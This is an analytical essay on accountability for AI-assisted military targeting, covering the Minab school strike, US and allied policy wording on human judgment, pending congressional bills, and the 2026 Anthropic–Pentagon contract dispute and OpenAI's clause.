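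Nobody outside the military can test this yet. The reporting does not establish what Maven displayed for this site, how highly it ranked the site, or how long anyone reviewed it. Five people told The Washington Post, in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, that US forces were using Maven in the campaign, but that does not show what Maven contributed to selecting this target.

### The missing specialists

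Specialists in civilian harm reportedly did not assess the site. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut the staff who do this work, and in March 2025 news organizations reported that it planned to close the office.

Hegseth was about as far from this strike as an American official could be. He decided to do without the specialists roughly a year earlier, at the top of the department, and that decision affected every later campaign. He presumably knew nothing about the school, but he knew what the specialists were for, and he can answer for that decision.

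It is harder to show that the cuts caused these deaths. More specialists would have helped only if they had worked from recent images or local maps instead of the DIA's label, and if commanders who were bypassing automatic warnings had listened to the specialists.

The Pentagon could have built some of this work into the software. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that armed forces rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing methods can make the same errors faster.

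### From the first missile to the second

The crews who fired were closest to the strike in the causal chain but probably knew the least about it. A ship's crew launches a Tomahawk at coordinates and cannot see the target. Unlike the aircrew in the workshop example, who had a live picture of the building, these crews had no practical way to discover that the target was a school.

The UN mission found a brief interval between the two strikes on the school. The first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had gone. If the crews had already launched every missile, someone would have had to recognize the mistake and divert the second one within that interval. If they had not, someone had a chance to look at the results of the first hit. An article in Just Security calls for the Pentagon's investigators to establish which of these happened, because the duty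 to take constant care to spare civilians continues throughout an attack.

### What the warnings change in law

According to Just Security, failing to verify the target was itself a violation of the law of war. The target was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed that it had become civilian. Checking it was therefore feasible, and the approving commander and the planners had a duty to do so. The United States allows for reasonable mistakes made in good faith, but a mistake is harder to defend as reasonable if the commander bypassed a warning.

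Just Security judged individual criminal liability under command responsibility unlikely unless commanders "were specifically warned of the misclassification". Cohen's reporting only partly meets that condition. His sources described warnings that the data were old, but he does not report that any warning identified the building as a school.

Just Security also applied too strict a test, the Rome Statute's standard for civilian superiors. Under the military standard, repeated alerts would help prove that the commanders should have known. But if the staff honestly believed they were striking a naval base, they probably committed no crime for which the commanders could be held responsible.

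The warnings matter more for the commanders' own conduct. Someone who sees that a target needs rechecking but approves it unchecked has arguably accepted a serious risk of hitting civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether such recklessness is enough for a war crime. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

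A court-martial for dereliction of duty looks more realistic, and Just Security recommends one. The prosecution would have to show that a particular officer had a duty to update the record or recheck the target, and failed to do so. If a senior commander had waived the checks for everyone, junior officers could say they were following instructions, and the case would depend on whether the commander had the authority to waive them. This route would not apply to Hegseth, who is a civilian.

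### What the UN mission found

In September 2026 the UN mission went further than Just Security and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission identified the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks that kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects. It made the same finding about a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd on the day of the Minab strike. Central Command denies responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

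The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. It did not say that anyone chose the building because it was a school. In the passage Reuters quotes, it wrote that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which the mission considered worse than negligence.

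An attack is legally "indiscriminate" if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The missiles hit the building their planners had selected, but the mission presumably thought that planners who do not confirm that a building is military have not directed the attack at a military objective.

Other lawyers could dispute this finding. The Rome Statute lists no crime under that name, and Additional Protocol I makes an indiscriminate attack a grave breach only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm. The dispute would be over whether taking a known risk with bad data can be a war crime, which is the question that matters for AI-assisted strikes.

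The finding is also about a state rather than a person, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) that investigators had no access to Iran and that the hostilities had severely disrupted access to information. The US government did not answer the mission's requests for information and meetings in June. The mission had good physical evidence of what the missiles hit, but it probably had to infer what American commanders knew.

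### The unpublished inquiry

An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that a strike had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran in early March, and The Intercept (2026) reported that Hegseth refused to back him up. In June, according to Reuters, Trump said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

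A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation. Members of Congress say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. On May 19 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

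The Pentagon also skipped a standard review, according to Cohen's sources. DIA analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike to work out what happened, but as of early July, nobody had asked them to. The sources said senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a DIA review contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and that it took longer because the failures went back years and involved many people.

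Using an investigator from outside the command was sensible, but it protects the inquiry's independence much less if the command then controls the report. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews. Commanders still planning strikes on Iran could have used that information to check their own target lists for the same mistake.

In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months by then, according to the summary in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. It is unclear whether the armed forces have disciplined anyone, since they can reprimand an officer without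 announcing it.

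## What official wording on human responsibility requires

Commanders who skip a check before an AI-assisted strike may break the law of war, but they would have trouble breaking most official statements about military AI. These ask for "appropriate" judgment, "clear" responsibility or a "responsible" chain of command, and a commander can usually claim to have supplied all of them. Five questions help to show how much a statement demands:

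- Who has to act?
- When do they have to act?
- What do they have to know?
- What power do they have to refuse or stop the strike?
- What happens to them if they fail?

For the furniture workshop, a rule covering all five might require the approving commander, on the day before the strike, to look at an image less than two days old and to take the building off the list if there was no such image. A commander who skipped the check might face a disciplinary inquiry. None of the official texts below is nearly that specific, and their drafters had some good reasons for leaving out such detail.

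### Responsibility, judgment, oversight and control

Officials often use "responsibility", "judgment", "oversight" and "control" as if they meant the same thing, but only responsibility can be taken on after a strike. A general who first learns of a bombing once it is over can still accept responsibility for it, but can no longer judge the target or oversee or control the strike. Responsibility constrains a strike only if someone is assigned a duty beforehand, and the wording "a human remains responsible" does not assign one.

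Judgment means someone weighed the facts and decided before the attack. Oversight means someone watches while the system works. Control means someone can change what happens, by setting limits beforehand or stepping in.

A person can have judgment, oversight or control without the other two. An officer who picks a bridge as the target for a cruise missile has exercised judgment, even if nobody can redirect the missile in flight. A technician whose drone still sends video but no longer accepts commands has oversight without control. An operator who can stop a strike but doesn't know who is in the building has control but little basis for judgment.

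The United States prefers "judgment" for this reason. American diplomats have argued at the UN that human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, only human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it. This standard makes sense for a torpedo, but it also allows the judgment to come long before the strike.

### The Pentagon's directive

The best-known official wording comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by KTVZ. The directive first appeared in 2012, and its definitions figured in the Pentagon's 2026 contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

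The Directive requires weapons to be designed to leave room for human judgment, but this does not guarantee that anyone uses it. A separate sentence requires the people who authorize or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. That sets a minimum standard for their conduct, though it consists mostly of law that already applied.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, before the 2023 revision, that Pentagon policy never uses the phrase "in the loop", although news reports often describe it as requiring a human to stay there. The Directive instead requires senior officials to conduct a demanding review of most proposals for autonomous weapons, before development and again before the weapon enters service. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the revision expanded the text from 15 pages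 to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits on developing these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers.

"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows the difficulty with an example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. An operator chose the formation, so the drones count as semi-autonomous when they take off. It is unclear whether they are still semi-autonomous if they hunt for single tanks across the area, or whether the commander's original approval covers a target that turns out not to be a tank.

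### Whether the Directive covers target lists

The Directive governs autonomous functions in weapon systems, so it covers a drone that points out possible targets to its own operator. It does not clearly cover a program such as Maven, which proposes targets to a headquarters that may strike them with any of a dozen weapons.

The Minab strike illustrates the gap. Firing a Tomahawk at coordinates a person chose raises no problem under the Directive, because a human selected the target. Targeting doctrine and the law of war, not the Directive, cover how the school got onto the target list and how long anyone spent reviewing it. Just Security observes that AI in the Iran war was used to advise on steps taken before anyone aimed a weapon, which challenges a policy built around the weapon itself.

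On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December.

Little in the memorandum suggests that the update will require more of the people who approve strikes. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and its only explicit mention of human oversight is a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises "clear lines of accountability". In the memorandum itself, though, commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations about free speech, ideological bias,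 surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and that paragraph does not mention civilians in a target area.

It also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An army that fixed its software only after bombing the wrong house could meet that definition. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, which may be stricter.

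The Pentagon may already have made a bigger change. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, summarizes a Bloomberg report of June 25, 2026 about new American targeting doctrine. By this account, the Pentagon approved the doctrine in April without announcing it, and a commander may now supervise strikes that AI initiates, with a veto, instead of approving each one in advance. A company blog is a weak source for such an important claim, and only the 2018 manual is public. If the account is right, a strike would go ahead unless the commander vetoed it, so an officer's inattention would no longer delay it.

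### The Political Declaration, NATO, Britain and Australia

In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It says that military AI must be accountable, including through use within a "responsible human chain of command and control". NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use require that "clear human responsibility shall apply". In November 2024 Britain's defense ministry issued JSP 936, which sets rules for its own staff. JSP 936 builds on a 2022 policy that calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life.

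All three cover military AI in general, so they reach decision support in a way that the Directive does not.

| Text | Who must act | When | Knowing what | Power to refuse or stop | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators, with senior officials for reviews | Reviews before development and before use. No time set for a strike | How the weapon works | Trained operators can switch functions off | None of its own |
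| Political Declaration | "Relevant personnel" and senior officials | Not set | The system's abilities and limits | States can deactivate a system that misbehaves | None, and it is not legally binding |
| NATO principles | Not named | Not set | Systems should be "appropriately understandable" | Forces can deactivate a system that misbehaves | None |
| British policy and JSP 936 | Designated senior officers for AI, and users | Throughout the system's life | Enough to understand the system, in its context | "Clearly defined means" of control | None specific to a strike |

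The column on knowledge covers what users should know about the machine. The Declaration says users should understand a system well enough to make "context-informed judgments" and avoid automation bias, which goes further than the other texts. Even so, an officer who knows Maven's error rates may not know that a particular building is a school.

The power to stop a system has a similar limit. The NATO text and the Declaration address systems that show unintended behavior, such as a drone that leaves its assigned area. A program that recommends striking a school because its database lists the site as a naval base is working as designed. An officer who doubts that recommendation needs the authority to reject it and a commander who tolerates the delay, but neither text provides for this.

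The Declaration's chain-of-command condition is especially easy to meet. The White House memorandum defines a chain of command as the designated succession of people through whom authority passes, and every regular army has one. A chain of command can fit this definition even if it has stopped working, as General Yamashita said his had in 1945.

Australia's policy of March 2026 is also a set of principles, and the officer with 90 seconds to decide found no accompanying standard in doctrine. That officer's article in The Cove compares the wording used by Australia's partners. The Americans must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the British for "appropriate human oversight". The difference could matter in a coalition strike, because a British officer who monitors a partner's system has arguably provided oversight, while an American working alongside is supposed to be able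 to make a decision.

### Why governments keep the wording flexible

According to Just Security, the American mission to the UN explained in 2016 that its phrase was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgment depends on the setting. This is a good argument. A rule that demanded ten minutes of review for every target would leave a ship defenseless against a missile that arrives in 33 seconds. Yet ten minutes is probably far too short for reviewing the case of a man software has marked as a militant because of his phone records.

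Loose wording also makes it easier for governments to endorse a text. More than 50 governments with very different weapons have endorsed the Political Declaration, and few would have accepted a fixed review time. Once a government has endorsed it, lawyers and officers in its defense ministry can cite the text when they ask for better training or a slower schedule.

Defenders add that the real limits on what a captain at a screen may do are outside the Directive, in reviews, training, rules of engagement and approval thresholds, and that these can be strict. For example, risky strikes on ISIS once went up to the head of US Central Command, which the Directive does not mention.

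But those limits are usually secret, and commanders can change them in an afternoon, as Israel's high command did on October 7, 2023. The American high command could raise its limit on civilian deaths without changing the Directive.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows any distance between the responsible human and the decision that the armed forces are prepared to call appropriate. Suppose an American officer approved each target in about 20 seconds, as the Israeli officer B. says he did. Critics could say that the officer had failed to take precautions under the law of war. They would struggle to show a breach of the "appropriate levels" wording, because the Pentagon could reply that 20 seconds was appropriate for that kind of target. It could say the same about ten seconds, or about a general who approved the whole category a month earlier.

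A government could fix this and still keep the flexible phrase. Before a campaign, it could require each command to write down its answers to the five questions for every type of strike and give them to an inspector or a legislative committee, in secret if necessary. The answers for missile defense would differ from those for strikes on houses in a city. If a commander then allowed less time or weaker evidence than the document required, an inquiry could compare what happened with the written answers.

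### Bills before the US Congress

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a requirement for human judgment in its draft of the annual defense authorization act for 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the draft as barring AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If this became law, a defense secretary could not drop the phrase, but it would still be undefined.

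The draft's technical requirements do more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists a way for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

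The committee also adopted the phrase "ultimate human responsibility", the subject of a separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Kelly defines it as the ability of a commander or operator "to exercise informed human agency", which includes understanding the situation and being able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force. This definition requires knowledge and control before and during a strike, which makes it more useful than a promise to take the blame.

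Kelly's bill then weakens the demand with the words "when appropriate given system design", which appear in the definition and in three of the design requirements. A company that built a weapon with no means of recall could argue that the design made recall inappropriate. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that his amendment would stop the Pentagon from removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That is doubtful if the qualification survives in the final law.

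Other parts of Kelly's bill are stronger. It would require regular tests of how well operators identify targets without the software, let operators report an unreliable system without fear of reprisal, and create a permanent Pentagon office for reducing civilian harm. It would also require reports of cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody carried out the strike. Reports of these near misses would be the best evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes.

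Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would have the Pentagon identify a "designated commander" accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. The bill defines the commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the system. For a system used across the Middle East, that would presumably be the four-star head of Central Command.

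Naming a person in advance is better than naming one afterwards. But under Schiff's definition that person is the officer furthest away in rank, and a "class of engagements" could include a whole campaign. The designated commander must also exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", but at the Iran war's early pace of 340 targets a day, a general working around the clock would have about four minutes for each. The definition also excludes civilians, so a defense secretary who set the pace would not be accountable under it.

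One line in Schiff's bill directly addresses the problem found in the experiments on human review. The bill says testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Congress could require the Pentagon to measure this just by changing "may" to "shall".

Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* focuses on what the responsible person must know. The Pentagon would have to identify each person responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending a use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to check every target against a second source not generated exclusively by AI. Missile defense would be exempt.

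Beyer's requirement for a second source is the most concrete in any of the bills, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. People, not software, had written the outdated label, and an officer could have complied with the rule by checking Maven's recommendation against the old database record. The rule would also need to limit how old the second source can be and require it to be independent of whatever the software had used.

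The House version of the authorization act would close the gap over target lists by requiring the Pentagon to extend its policies, including the Directive, to AI that influences decisions to use force. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies the provision as section 1513. The committee's text names target development and the matching of weapons to targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". The Pentagon would still write the new requirements, which Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) says would cover approval, oversight and testing, and would vary with the risk.

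None of this was law by mid-October. On July 23, the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill (BillTrack50, 2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared a bill passed by the full House with one that had only cleared committee in the Senate. If negotiators combined the House's coverage of decision support with the Senate's record-keeping, investigators could at least reconstruct what an officer saw before approving a target.

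### Geneva and Shenzhen

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. A draft that diplomats worked on in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is stronger than the American wording because it asks for control as well as judgement, so an early decision would not be enough without some continuing limit on what the weapon does. The draft also mentions limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, which would restrict how long before a strike the human can decide and how many targets one decision can cover. The phrase "context-appropriate" lets each government choose the limits.

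On November 21, 2026, the participating governments decided to begin developing rules and gave their experts two years to write them. They did not decide whether the rules will be binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The United States had wanted a five-year process ending in a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so an officer who approves a list from Maven in 20 seconds would fall outside them, even if the officer adds no more judgment than such a weapon would.

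The same month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In the Chinese account, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

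Involvement is a weaker demand than control, since a clerk who copies coordinates is involved in a strike without controlling it. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. That statement had no means of enforcement either, but it identified a particular decision, and each government could cite it to the other.

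## The 2026 contract dispute over "human responsibility"

Companies that supply AI to the military also set rules for its use in their contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hours after the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, Anthropic's rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force".

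### How the talks broke down

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions.

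On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of defense work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label.

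Altman's wording changed during the same two days. In a February 26 memo to staff, quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, he wrote that AI "should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons". In a post the next day, quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he gave the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". The second wording could allow the autonomous lethal weapons that the first rules out, as long as a human is responsible for their use.

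### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language on the same page sets a narrower limit. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract language does not include the words "human responsibility".

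"All lawful purposes" allows any lawful use unless another phrase excludes it. In practice, the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful. The same sentence requires the use to be consistent with "operational requirements" and established oversight protocols, which the department presumably also writes.

The phrase "independently direct" describes a model that steers a weapon with no person involved. It does not cover a model that ranks 80 buildings for an officer who must approve each one, no matter how little thought the officer gives each approval.

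The last phrase limits the promise to cases where another rule already requires human control. In those cases, the clause adds only a contractual right for OpenAI to complain, and in all others it does not stop the model from directing the weapon. Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomous weapons, calls for human judgment, which American diplomats distinguish from control. The department could therefore argue that the Directive does not require "human control" at all. OpenAI would presumably answer that both sides meant the phrase to include the Directive, which the next sentence of the contract cites.

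The clause also bars the system from taking over other "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker", again only where the same laws and policies require that approval. This part of the clause comes closest to covering target lists. But a model that recommends a target has not taken over the approval, so the clause would be satisfied even if a person approved the recommendation with a hurried click.

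Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had both accepted terms that refer to "certain existing legal authorities". Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes him as calling this the same compromise that Anthropic had rejected. If he is right, Anthropic rejected those terms because it wanted a limit that did not depend on other rules.

### If the department changes its policy

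If department policy required a person to approve every vehicle that a drone attacks, the clause, read literally, would forbid an OpenAI model to direct those drones on its own. If the department then dropped that requirement inside a marked combat zone, the clause would allow the model to do so there, without any change to the contract.

OpenAI rejects this reading. It says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, made the same argument online. In a reply reported by Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants, and that the published language does not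 require it to keep following the current ones. He thought the contract did seem to bind the department on surveillance, where the limits come from statutes, not just department policy.

On weapons, the published text favors Bullock. The sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date. The Directive's date, January 25, 2023, appears in a sentence about testing. An unpublished part of the contract could still settle the point in OpenAI's favor.

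The disagreement matters in practice because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the Directive. If the new version requires less of commanders, OpenAI and the department may disagree about which version binds them, and outsiders may never learn of the dispute.

### A ban on a use and a promise of responsibility

The table puts the five questions from the discussion of official wording to both companies' terms.

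| | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI's published clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The Pentagon, by keeping Claude out of that use | Whoever law or department policy names |
| When | At all times | Whenever another rule requires human control |
| Knowing what | Not specified | Nothing about the target, though weapon systems need testing before deployment |
| Power to refuse or stop | Anthropic has none once the model is running | OpenAI can filter requests |
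| Consequence | A breach of contract, if anyone notices | The same, and OpenAI could end the contract |

Altman's phrase taken alone answers none of the five, except to say that somebody human is responsible.

A ban is easier to check than a promise of human responsibility. An inspector could ask whether Claude had directed a weapon at a target that no person had chosen or approved, and would usually get a clear answer. Some cases would be hard, such as the drone swarm that arrives after the tanks it was sent to attack have scattered. A promise of human responsibility is almost impossible to break, because a general can keep it after any strike by accepting the blame.

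Neither Anthropic's two exceptions nor OpenAI's published clause covers decision support. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Claude was in use inside Maven when the Iran war began. If a model had suggested the school in Minab as a target and an officer had approved it, neither company's wording would have forbidden that. The companies and the Pentagon were fighting over weapons that act without a human decision, but as far as anyone outside knows, humans formally made the decisions in the strikes that went wrong in this period.

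### What a supplier can enforce

A contractual limit is of little use to a supplier that cannot detect a breach. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual". The company cannot see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude has a tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. Once a model is running on military systems, Anthropic cannot change it or shut it down. If the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a news report or not at all.

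OpenAI argues that its arrangement is stronger because it does not depend on the contract alone. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapon itself. The company keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers that can flag or refuse a prompt. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. Mulligan said usage policies on their own "are not a guarantee of anything", and Judge Lin's later findings about Anthropic's position support her view.

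These measures work better against autonomous weapons than against target lists, but they do not prevent all autonomous weapons. Running models only in the cloud rules out some, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a data center. A model in the cloud could still steer a drone whose link is working, or pick the targets before launch. OpenAI is therefore too confident when it says that fully autonomous weapons would require its models to run on the device.

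A classifier has even less information. If an analyst asks for the 50 buildings in a city most likely to store weapons, the classifier can process the request but cannot detect whether a reviewer will spend an hour on each building or approve the whole list in ten minutes. OpenAI's engineers might notice the pace of review. But as The Intercept observed, the company has not explained how they could oversee a department with more than two million service members, and it is unclear whether they could stop anything. Ending the contract would not help people in buildings the military had already bombed.

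OpenAI's technical controls also raise a question about the Pentagon's reasons. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access. By its own account, OpenAI has more influence over a running system than Anthropic ever had. If the Pentagon accepted that from OpenAI, a supplier's ability to interfere cannot have been its whole objection. OpenAI may have won acceptance by conceding that the Pentagon would decide how to use the technology. CNBC reported that Altman told his staff Hegseth would have the final say over its use.

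### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the complaint to media reports about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to that use.

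Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier cannot become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Altman made a similar point for OpenAI, saying he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government.

This is a strong argument against requiring a supplier's approval in real time. A commander with 90 seconds to decide has no time to call a software company, and the company's staff are unelected. The argument is weaker against a ban written into the contract, because commanders would know about it in advance and could use other software for that job. It also leaves the Pentagon with the duty to set the limits it won't let suppliers set, so those limits are only as good as its own loosely worded rules. The appeal to democracy would be stronger if Congress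 had written the rules or if voters could read them.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He objected that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. In a January email to Michael, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier usually knows more about this than its customer and has a duty to tell the customer what it knows. Anthropic also offered to help the department move to another company's product.

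The argument from reliability has two limits. It concerns present models, so better test results should weaken it. It also applies to uses the ban doesn't cover, because a model too unreliable to choose a target alone is just as unreliable when it recommends one. The only difference is that a person reviews the recommendation. Anthropic's position assumes this person will catch enough of the model's mistakes, but the experiments with cadets and random advice give that assumption mixed support at best.

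### A contract the public cannot read

OpenAI has published only excerpts of its agreement. It says government rules prevent it from releasing the rest because the contract covers a classified system. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation, then told one questioner that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear up the doubts.

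Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Kahn reported that Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment there, described the apparent extra restrictions as "window dressing". His colleague Boaz Barak defended the deal, saying that Anthropic had expected too much from contract language, since suppliers would always depend partly on how the department interpreted it. That is probably true, but it is also a reason not to rely much on OpenAI's clause.

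On March 2, OpenAI announced additions to the agreement. Under them, the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, said he did not believe the contract excluded those agencies. A former Pentagon official called the word "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card".

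Even with that word, the new language prohibits a use whether or not another rule does. The March additions did not change the weapons clause, so it still prohibits only what some other rule already prohibits.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it, as Parloff explains. Judge Lin, in California, sided with Anthropic on March 26, but on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the appeals judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

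In her final ruling on August 27, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law he relied on, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. As evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, she cited an email Michael sent Amodei about the contract on March 4, the day after the formal designation: "I think we are very close here." She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

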